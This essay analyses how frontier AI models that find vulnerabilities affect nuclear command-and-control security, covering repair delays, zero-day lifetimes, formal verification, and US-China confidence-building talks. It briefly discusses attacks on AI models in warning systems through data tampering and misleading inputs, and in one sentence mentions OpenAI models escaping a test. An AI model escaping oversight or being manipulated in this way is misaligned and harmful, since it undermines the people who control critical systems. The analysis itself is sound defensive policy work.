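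In June 2026, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's frontier model Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive, classified US government systems within hours, in tests that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time (WGAU, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Twelve days earlier, Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", naming the head of the NSA as his source.

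The two accounts differ on the most important point, whether the model broke into the networks or only found places where it might. Neither mentions nuclear command systems, and no government appears to have said publicly that it has used a frontier model to search one for flaws. The tests probably still helped the defence, because the networks' owner learned about the flaws and could start repairing them.

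### Why repair takes longer than discovery

Engineers have to check that each repair does not block a genuine order, officials have to approve it, and crews have to install it at every site. This caution is justified because a repair can itself break something important. If each repair independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so, a thousand repairs would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one such failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If a model reported a thousand flaws in a week, it would therefore be hard to fix them all safely.

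Suppose an attacker gets a new model *m* months before the defender gets an equivalent one, and the defender then needs *r* months to complete its repairs. The attacker has up to

window = m + r

months in which to use what it finds. With a six-month gap and a two-year repair, the window is 30 months. Giving the defender the newest model immediately would shorten it by six months, while halving the repair time would shorten it by twelve.

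Commercial components can make the delay before a flaw is repaired more dangerous, because a published patch helps attackers find the flaw. A household that installs the patch that evening is safer, but a command post that needs a year to certify it may be more exposed during that year than if nobody had found the flaw.

Access to models is uneven too. NATO's communications agency uses OpenAI's models to protect the alliance's networks and has processed up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, though that volume is little indication of how many flaws anyone repaired. But a defender that relies on one company's model can lose it in the middle of a search. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of a decision by their own government, as DiMolfetta reported.

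Changing encryption is slow even with the president's backing. A June 2026 order requires federal agencies to move their most valuable systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). On 2 December, the NSA asked the owners of national security systems, which include military command systems, to move faster, after AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that put existing encryption at risk.

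*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. *NSA, CISA and ONCD say AI firms disclosed crypto findings* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the agencies involved see no immediate, widespread threat. But the NSA also warned that some equipment has protections built in for its whole working life, so a new algorithm may require new hardware.

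The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. This is a greater threat to nuclear secrets that stay useful for years. An old message describing the network's structure might still help an adversary in ten years, while a launch order is no use to an eavesdropper once its codes have expired.

The new encryption may not last either. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. Independent cryptographers judged that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. In case the new encryption does fail, the NSA wants "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another quickly. That would shorten repairs, but the swapping mechanism would need strong protection, because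 an intruder who controlled it could install a weak algorithm.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

An attacker who has found a flaw needs it to stay secret until the day of the attack. If somebody else discovers and reports it with yearly chance *d*, the share of flaws still secret after *t* years is

(1 − d)ᵗ

In 2017 the research organisation RAND studied a private group's collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders had publicly disclosed about 5.7% of them after a year. At that rate, 75% would still be secret after five years, compared with 3% if AI models raised the rate to 50% a year.

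The formula is a simplification, and RAND's other results do not fit it well. A constant rate of 5.7% a year implies an average life of about 17 years, but RAND found an average of 6.9 years, which would require a constant rate of about 13.5%. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5, according to the summary in Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*.

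| Yearly chance of disclosure | Still secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's one-year figure) | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 13.5% (matches RAND's average life) | 87% | 48% | 23% |
| 50% (illustrative, with AI models) | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Herr and Ablon (2017) warn in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the rediscovery rate depends heavily on the period examined. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the rate was below 1% over the first ninety days and reached 40% over the whole life of the collection, which was small and possibly unusual. The study counted flaws that became public, whereas a government would most like to know which flaws its rivals also hold.

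Even then, one exploit dealer put the average shelf life closer to one year and the maximum at three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. His customers may have wanted exploits for browsers and other heavily studied products, which would make his experience compatible with RAND's findings.

Faster disclosure hurts complicated attacks most. Suppose a plan needs a different flaw in each of four channels, and each flaw stays secret or is disclosed independently of the others. At RAND's one-year disclosure rate, the chance that all four are still secret after five years is about 31%. At a rate of 50% a year, it falls to about one in a million, while a single flaw shared by all four channels would still have a 3% chance of staying secret.

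All these figures describe software that many people can examine. If *k* groups search a program and each has a yearly chance *s* of finding and reporting a given flaw, then

d = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 50 groups each have a 1.4% chance, *d* is about 50%. A secret launch program has only one searcher, its owner. If the owner is no better than any of the 50, *d* is 1.4%, and 93% of the flaws are still there after five years. A spy who steals the code becomes a second searcher, but has a strong incentive not to disclose any flaws they find.

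Secrecy thus keeps out most attackers and most helpers. The owner can compensate by searching much harder than any single outsider would, which a frontier model makes affordable for the first time. Using several models would help, because a spy with a different model may find flaws that the owner's model misses. Suppose the owner's search finds and removes 70 of 100 flaws, and a spy then steals the repaired code. If both use the same model and it always misses the same flaws, the spy finds none of the remaining 30. If the spy's search is just as good but independent of the owner's, it finds about 21.

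### What a machine-checked proof covers

Formal verification can rule out a specified kind of flaw, but it used to be too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

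In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed that a model can do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The method starts from the small test programs that developers already use for fuzzing:

1. Software converts each fuzzing test into a precise statement, which is that the program will end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, whatever input it receives up to a set size.
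2. Claude writes a proof of that statement for the compiled program, the version that a processor actually runs.
3. A separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if one is wrong.
4. Where the statement is false, the attempt exposes a bug. Claude prepares a repair and tries again.

Because of the third step, nobody has to trust the model. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are an unusually good task for language models because an invented argument does no harm. The checker rejects it, and the model has to try again. This matters for a nuclear command system, where officials would rightly hesitate to accept a model's claim that code is safe.

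Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

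The comparison with seL4 makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the software does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash. A program that accepted a forged launch order without crashing would pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of finding such logic flaws with language models, and the simplest worked best.

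Engineers could also try to prove the stronger property, but they would first have to specify it correctly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that specification is now the bottleneck because models have made proofs easier to produce. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the point is sound. If the specification says that one source is enough to confirm an order, a flawless proof will show only that the program follows that bad rule. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about the technique but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

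A proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as its mathematical model describes. Anthropic's proofs use a model of RISC-V processors, which have a fairly simple design. A few days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented an end-to-end proof for a program on the more complicated x86 processors that many ordinary computers use. Both projects examine the compiled program, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. That could help the owner of an old system who no longer has or trusts the original tools, although someone would first have to model the old processor.

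Proving software correct works best for small programs with a clear job, such as checking a code or deciding whether two sources agree. These programs are among the most important in a command system. Proofs would not have prevented the Wyoming outage, however, and would not stop an insider or a jammer.

### Replacing old equipment

NNSA officials told auditors that because current nuclear weapons are old, they generally have few computer components at risk, but that the models due after 2030 may have more, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*. MeriTalk's *GAO Chides NNSA for Pace in Addressing Cyber Threats* reports that the agency was adding digital systems to weapons while its work on the risks was still in its "early stages".

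Militaries cannot realistically keep the old command equipment forever. Its parts wear out, the people who understand it retire, and nobody can monitor or repair it remotely. Digital equipment can send a message by more routes, record network activity and receive a software fix when someone finds a flaw. These features also give an intruder more places to enter and more to change.

The formula for common-cause failure shows how better equipment can make a worse network. Suppose that each old channel fails 20% of the time, and that a flaw shared by all the old channels takes effect 0.1% of the time. New channels fail only 5% of the time, but they share suppliers and software, so the chance of a shared failure is 1%. With invented numbers like these, the results for four channels are:

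| Network | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| Four old channels | 0.26% |
| Four new channels | 1.00% |
| Three new channels and one old one | 0.20% |

Each new channel is four times as reliable as an old one, yet the all-new network is almost four times as likely to fail completely. The mixed network is the best of the three because a flaw in the new software doesn't affect the old channel. The old channel must be fully separate for this to work. If its messages pass through a new digital switch, the advantage disappears.

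Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that the United States should use modernisation to rethink the design, rather than simply replace each Cold War system with a newer version. They are especially worried about attacks on the people who run nuclear forces. An adversary could use commercial data to identify a maintenance team, then deceive or threaten its members through private phones and email accounts that no military network monitors. Neither new equipment nor a proof protects against such an attack.

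### AI inside the command system

A defender can use AI without putting it into the chain of command. A model can search the code on a replica for flaws and write proofs for a checker to confirm, and engineers can then switch it off. They have time to notice its mistakes, whereas a model that summarises warning data during a crisis has to be right within minutes.

Such a model might still help by noticing an intruder's unusual behaviour or comparing readings from more sensors than a tired officer can. Several of the experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed expected technology to increase confidence in warning. This could be valuable to a government that fears false alarms or false data.

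But the model also gives an attacker new targets. The attacker could tamper with its training data, feed it misleading signals, or break into the company that supplies it. Engineers can repair an ordinary program by correcting a faulty line, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and engineers may not find out which ones caused a mistake. They also cannot prove in general that the model will interpret every warning correctly.

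If one AI model interpreted both the radar and the satellite data, a single error could make two independent sensors appear to agree. Using the same model in several command posts would create the same weakness. A state could limit the damage by giving officers the original readings alongside the model's summary, and by keeping the warning system able to work with the model turned off.

Keeping a human "in the loop" is a weaker safeguard if that person sees only what the model has selected. Shaw and colleagues say the rule may be "necessary but insufficient", since AI can undermine the information people use to decide. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that if AI speeds up a crisis, officials may have to rely on AI to keep up, making it unclear how much control they still have.

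### Simple backups and fail-safe reviews

A launch order is short enough to send by a slow radio link, a telephone call or a messenger with a piece of paper, none of which needs modern software. A channel that can do almost nothing except carry such orders is also easier to verify, because it has few features and possible states. Satellite warning data, however, can't be processed by hand. Manual backups therefore help a country retaliate after an attack much more than they help it launch on warning.

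These backups have drawbacks. People forget procedures they never practise, paper codes can be lost or stolen, and every extra route for a genuine order might also carry a false one. The old channel in the mixed network also needs spare parts and trained crews, and its owner will be tempted to retire it whenever budgets are tight. But if nobody can be sure what flaws the next model will find, a backup that doesn't depend on software is worth considerable inconvenience.

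A state can check whether such arrangements would work by conducting a *fail-safe review*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, defines this as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct one that covers AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. Both assumptions are less safe for a system that contains AI or depends on suppliers who use it.

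A review of this kind would look beyond a command system's code, perhaps at which components all the channels share, how long each repair takes, and whether crews can still send an order if every screen fails. It would need people who understand nuclear operations and people who understand frontier models, and NTI points out that few people know both subjects. Reviewers would also need to check that genuine orders can still get through, because locks and confirmations added to prevent unauthorised use could make those orders easier to block.

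Reviews also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them, as happened with some of the recommendations the Air Force received before the Wyoming outage.

### Who gains, and when

Over the long term, better models probably favour the defender of a small, isolated and well-understood system. The owner can search it for flaws every month, prove the most important parts correct and keep an independent backup, while the attacker still has to get in and cannot rehearse the attack. The defender's advantage is much less certain for dual-use networks, which are larger, change more often and contain more commercial software.

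Even a good defender will never run out of flaws to fix while new code keeps arriving. If modernisation adds 20 exploitable flaws a year and the defender removes 30% of the total each year, the number left eventually settles at about 47. If the defender removes 70%, it settles at about 9. The long-run number therefore depends on how fast the defender repairs flaws compared with how fast new code adds them.

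Attackers will have the advantage for the next several years, at least where they can obtain the code. They can use a new model the day they get it, while defenders have to certify and install each repair. States with poor access to models or too few engineers will take longest to make repairs. India or Pakistan might still be making its first serious repairs when the United States and China have finished theirs, which could leave it more exposed relative to its rivals than it is today.

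The transition from old equipment to new is probably the riskiest period. Old flaws remain while the new equipment adds its own, and engineers may remove the old backups before they fully understand the replacements. Workers also have to open and reconnect systems that nobody normally touches, and each time they could make a mistake or let in malware.

An attacker's incentives could also change during these years. A government with a good exploit may learn that its rival plans to replace the vulnerable equipment by 2030. The exploit might be useless after that, which would give the government an added reason to use it in a crisis in 2029. A defender can reduce this pressure by replacing its channels at different times and keeping the dates secret, so that a rival never knows whether its exploit still works.

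## What states could promise, disclose and check

Repairs protect a state's own command system, but they don't limit what its rivals attempt or ease their fears. Agreements between states might do both to some extent. Proposals for such agreements can be grouped by what they act on.

| Measure | What it might fix | How a rival could check it | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to enter nuclear command systems | Intrusions that look like preparation for attack | Hardly at all | It gives up intelligence and wartime options |
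| Reserve such operations for top leaders | Careless intrusions by lower officials | Hardly at all | It admits that the operations exist |
| Limit or declare AI models | Fear of a secret capability | No accepted method | The models are commercial products |
| Share models, repairs and reports of flaws | Flaws in the other side's systems | The recipient can test what it gets | The recipient may use them to attack |
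| Crisis channels and procedures | Intrusions whose purpose the victim misreads | Partly, by using them | A question reveals what the victim has found |

### Promises not to intrude

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made an early proposal of this kind in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014). He wanted the United States, Russia and China to agree to rule out cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command and control, according to Marks's *CNAS: Make cyber deals with Russia, China* (2014). *Why We Must Prohibit Cyberattacks on Nuclear Systems* (Futter, 2018) argued for a similar ban between the United States and Russia.

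A ban on attacks still permits spying, and the victim usually can't tell the two apart. Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, therefore considered a promise not to enter the core of the other side's command system at all, even to gather intelligence. The study came out of several years of meetings between the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, and Chinese and American experts wrote it together. They described several forms the promise could take:

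1. The two governments agree on a general description of the core, such as command posts, early-warning systems, weapons, the links between them and essential power supplies.
2. Each government gives the other a list of particular systems that are off limits. If it leaves a system off the list, the other side may enter that system without breaking the promise.
3. Neither government describes its core. One that finds an intruder notifies the suspected culprit, which must withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation.
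4. Any of these promises applies only in peacetime.

The Chinese experts generally welcomed the idea because they thought it would reduce the pressure on China to build more weapons and keep them on higher alert. The American experts found it inadvisable or impractical because they assumed that China would start any conflict, and they didn't want to give up a way of stopping its missiles. They also doubted that China would keep its word.

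In 2021 the Chinese participants doubted that their country could attack the American system as effectively as the United States could attack theirs, so China would have given up little by pledging not to attack. Chinese AI models have since narrowed the gap with American ones to months. With such a pledge now, China would probably give up more and the United States would probably gain more protection, which might make the bargain more even.

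The peacetime version may be harder to accept than it looks. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* says that cyberattacks on missiles almost certainly require hackers to get into the systems in advance. A state that wants to keep the wartime option would therefore have to break the peacetime promise. American policy already has this tension. The association's *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?* notes that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review warned others against attacking American command systems but did not mention extensive American efforts to infiltrate those of Russia, China and North Korea.

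Spying is also hard to give up because it is useful. Lindsay expects states to want access to a rival's command system for intelligence in peacetime and for disarming attacks in war. Perkovich and colleagues add that early warning of a nuclear strike is especially valuable intelligence. A government that can see its rival isn't preparing to fire has less reason to panic, so a complete ban would also remove a source of reassurance.

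Entangled systems make it hard to decide what any pledge should cover. Acton discusses Russian early-warning radars that also track satellites. If the pledge covers these radars, the United States may have to leave alone a system that is helping to destroy its satellites. If it doesn't, an American attack on them could still disable Russia's nuclear warning. A state might even connect more of its conventional systems to its nuclear ones so that the pledge protected both, which would make the entanglement worse.

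Verification is the other big obstacle. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is already inside its command system. If a rival that had broken in would still sign a pledge against intrusion 80% of the time, and an innocent rival always would, a signature lowers the estimate only to about 17%. The government could instead search its own system for a year, which needs nobody's consent. If the search had a 1% chance each week of finding an intruder that was there, a year without finding one would lower the original 20% to about 13%.

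A pledge could also make each remaining intrusion more alarming. Suppose a state faces ten intrusions, nine by spies and one by hackers preparing an attack. The pledge stops six of the spies' intrusions but not the hackers'. Only four intrusions remain, but the share that are preparations for attack rises from 10% to 25%. If the chance that a discovery provokes a dangerous reaction rises in proportion, from 1% to 2.5% per intrusion, the chance of at least one such reaction stays at about 10%. These numbers are invented, and a pledge that stopped more of the spying would do better. Even so, the third form on the list, which includes a procedure for what happens after a discovery, is probably more useful than a bare promise.

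### Why threats of retaliation don't fill the gap

A state that can't rely on a promise could try to deter intruders by threatening to punish them. Matteucci (2021), in *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, argues that this won't work against the most likely intrusions. Planting malware or a faulty computer part usually falls below the threshold of armed conflict, which is roughly the point at which a hostile act brings a military response. She wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the American government, and drew on visits to Strategic Command and about 25 earlier interviews.

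Matteucci gives three reasons. The first is that the United States cannot make a credible threat. Few would expect it to use nuclear weapons in response to hidden code, attacking the intruder's own command system would be dangerously destabilising, and milder punishments may not be enough to deter anyone.

The second reason is that the victim may not find the intruder or know who it is. Even if it does, it may be unable to tell spying from sabotage. A rational intruder holds back only if

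chance of detection × chance of correct attribution × punishment > gain

If a defender has a 1% chance of detecting an intruder each week, it will find the intruder within a year about 41% of the time. If it then identifies the culprit in half of those cases, the punishment has to be about five times as large as the intrusion's value to the attacker to deter it. Open-weight models probably raise that multiple by making attribution harder.

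Her third reason is that such a threat is hard to word. A vague threat is easy to ignore or misunderstand, but to make a clear one the United States would have to specify which systems and actions it covers, which could reveal secrets and commit the country to a response it might regret.

Matteucci accepts that the threat in the 2018 review might deter an openly hostile attack, but by then the countries would probably be at war. Her argument seems right for hidden intrusions. It also weakens the case for pledges, since a state that can't detect intruders can't detect cheating. She recommends assuming that intruders will get in, protecting a "thin line" of the most vital systems, and testing those systems constantly. She also favours talks with other nuclear powers, which might reduce the number of attempted intrusions.

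### Smaller promises

Perkovich and colleagues suggest some less demanding commitments. Each government could declare that only the authority that can order nuclear use may order an attack on the other's nuclear command system, by cyber or other means. Leaders would also take responsibility for anything their hackers did without permission. This would not stop a deliberate attack, but it might stop an ambitious unit from causing a crisis its leaders never considered. A rival couldn't verify compliance, but a government would still benefit from adopting the rule alone. Perkovich and Levite (2021) stress in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* that neither country needs to wait for the other.

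AI agents complicate such a rule, because an agent could move from an ordinary network into a sensitive one before anybody asked for permission. Leaders would have to approve the agent's limits beforehand. Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, researchers at the think tank IAPS, want new international norms for autonomous cyber-agents, according to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*. A norm barring agents from networks with a nuclear role would fit here, provided their operators knew which networks those were.

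The two sides could also promise not to interfere with early-warning satellites. They would not have to agree on where nuclear command begins and ends, or reveal which satellites serve which purpose. A narrower promise could ban only *spoofing*, which feeds a system false signals and is more dangerous than jamming, which blocks real ones. But the United States also uses these satellites to help intercept conventional missiles, so an enemy whose missiles were being intercepted might break the promise.

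The experts agreed that third parties are a serious danger, because one could pose as China while attacking the United States, or as the United States while attacking China. The American experts wanted each government to restrain hackers who work for it, operate from its territory or use its tools. The Chinese experts doubted that this was feasible in the political climate at the time. Restraining hackers has probably become harder since, because no government controls who downloads an open-weight model.

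### Why nobody can count models like missiles

Nuclear treaties work partly because inspectors can measure weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how inspectors distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no comparable test, because researchers can't yet examine a model's internal numbers and reach a conclusion about its dangers that other experts would all accept.

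Counting models would achieve little, because a country that deleted 90 of its 100 copies of a model could replace them by copying the other ten, which it could not do with missiles. Computer chips are physical and easier to count. Limiting them might slow the training of new models, but it would hardly restrict the use of existing ones. Anthropic's thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, and any limit that allowed ordinary commercial computing would also allow searches on that scale.

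Negotiators could instead limit what models can do. They would need a test, and the result would depend on the model's tools, its instructions and how long it ran. A state could also give inspectors a weakened copy. Even if inspectors tested the full model, the result would soon be out of date, as happened when Mythos Preview improved without a change of name. AISI's measurements up to February 2026 showed the length of task that models can complete doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold during a two-year negotiation.

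Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies develop these models, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. Companies would resist limits on a skill that comes largely from being good at programming, and their governments would probably support them.

### What disclosure would do

A weaker measure is to tell rivals about models without limiting the models. Governments could give notice before a release, publish test results or explain how they test. This might reduce surprise, but it could also cause the fear it is meant to relieve, because an official notice would carry the same alarming news as a company's announcement, with more authority. A state with access to a comparable model can respond by searching its own system for vulnerabilities, so disclosure is much more reassuring to that state than to one without access.

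Governments can share their methods for testing models more safely than the results, because the methods help the other side evaluate its own models without advertising a new weapon. But a shared test does not show what an intelligence agency does with a model afterwards.

States could also disclose what they do to protect their systems. American law has required a fail-safe review that includes nuclear command and warning systems, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Publishing the scope and date of such a review would reveal little, and it might convince rivals that a false alarm was less likely to end in a launch. It would not ease rivals' doubts about their own command systems.

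### Sharing tools and repairs with a rival

Unlike promises, sharing information could reduce the number of software flaws. The simplest way to do this is to publish repairs for common software, as companies already do. China and the United States also have a link between their *computer emergency response teams*, which coordinate responses to cyber incidents. Perkovich and colleagues suggest using it to share information about threats with strategic consequences.

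A private report about an unrepaired flaw is riskier, because the recipient's hackers could exploit the flaw the same day. The sender could protect itself by repairing its own systems first, but the recipient would then stay exposed longer, and other countries using the same software might still be vulnerable to both states.

The recipient also has reason to be suspicious, since a repair might contain a hidden flaw. A Russian commander is unlikely to install an American one on a launch computer. Formal verification could help, because Russia could check an American proof with its own checking program. But purpose-built launch software would be too secret to send abroad for proving.

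Giving a rival the model itself would be the most helpful form of sharing, but also the most alarming for the giver, because a model that can search Russian launch software for flaws can also search the software in American power stations. The American government moved in the opposite direction in June 2026, when it restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's best models. Open-weight models come closest to letting states share without trusting each other, but they also help every attacker.

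### Hotlines and procedures after an intrusion

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers opened in 1988, were staffed around the clock and exchanged treaty notifications. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link between the centers for questions about cyber incidents as well. The White House used it on 31 October 2016 to demand that Russia stop interfering in the American election. Nobody has publicly tested whether messages over the link could calm a government that had found malware in its nuclear command system.

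When the Carnegie study appeared, China and the United States already had a hotline between their defence ministries and a channel for senior officials to use during cyber incidents. In September 2026 they agreed to add a channel for AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The new channel seems best suited to accidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from a test in July, because an intelligence agency is unlikely to use it to report its own operation.

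A channel is more useful if both sides have agreed in advance what to say on it, as they would under the notify-and-withdraw procedure. A government wrongly accused of an intrusion could help find the real culprit. The victim can see whether the intrusion it found has ended, but not whether another remains.

Governments have good reasons to hesitate. The notice shows the intruder what the defenders can detect and confirms that the system matters. A state could also abuse the procedure by falsely claiming that an ordinary military network is nuclear to get rid of foreign spies. Diplomacy takes hours or days, while a president facing incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide. The procedure would help most with malware discovered early in a crisis, before any warning system showed an attack.

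### What the 2024 statement covers and where talks stand

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ..." (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The agreement covers only that decision. It does not mention hacking, the use of AI to find flaws in a rival's command system, or the use of AI in warning and planning. A president who ordered a launch because hackers had faked an attack would still have complied with the agreement. It has no means of verification and does not include the other seven nuclear-armed states.

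Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which also gives China a reason to say little.

Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), but both governments announced a regular dialogue along with the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add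 new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it may be weaker, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. As Bessent described it, the agreement does not address hacking.

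Lonergan describes the dialogue and the channel as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They are not arms control, because they set no limits and nobody enforces or verifies them.

Nuclear talks have produced less. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. That month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that any future agreement must be verifiable and include China, according to CGSR's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026). American and Russian officials had earlier put cybersecurity on the agenda of their strategic stability talks in Geneva, but Deep Cuts, an arms control project, saw no clear path to a cyber agreement that either side could verify.

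Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reports that the summit produced general language on nuclear risks but no specific steps to carry it out.

### Whether to raise civilian models in nuclear talks

AI talks and nuclear talks mostly deal with the two halves of this problem separately. The main argument for bringing civilian models into the nuclear talks is that a government's doubts about its command system depend on what it thinks a rival would do with those models. Officials in charge of nuclear forces could explain who must approve an operation against a command system and how they would react if they found an intruder. They could also agree that certain defensive changes, such as extra backups and separate power supplies, are no cause for alarm. A rival that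 heard about these changes in advance would be less likely to mistake them for preparations for war.

Talks could also prepare governments for the next model. If a company announces one that can break into well-protected systems, governments that have already agreed such announcements are not military signals might avoid overreacting.

A government cannot learn from talks whether its own software has flaws. An American promise not to use a model against Chinese command systems would give China almost no evidence that those systems are secure. Raising the subject might even increase doubt, because a Chinese delegation that asked about a particular American model would reveal that it was worried, and the Americans might wonder what it had found.

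Discussing AI models could also bring the rivalry over AI into the nuclear talks. A demand for limits on commercial models would probably fail, because Trump is reluctant to accept them and there is no way to verify them. Arguing over those limits could delay simpler steps, such as agreeing on a procedure for suspected intrusions. Leaving the models out would keep one of the hardest disputes over AI out of the talks, though the rivalry would remain.

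Discussing civilian AI models in talks between the United States and China would probably reduce doubt about command systems a little if the talks kept to how each side would interpret and respond to an intrusion. Talks about limiting the models themselves would probably not reduce that doubt and might add to it. Neither approach would do much to reassure India, Pakistan and North Korea, which may have more reason than the United States or China to doubt their own command systems.
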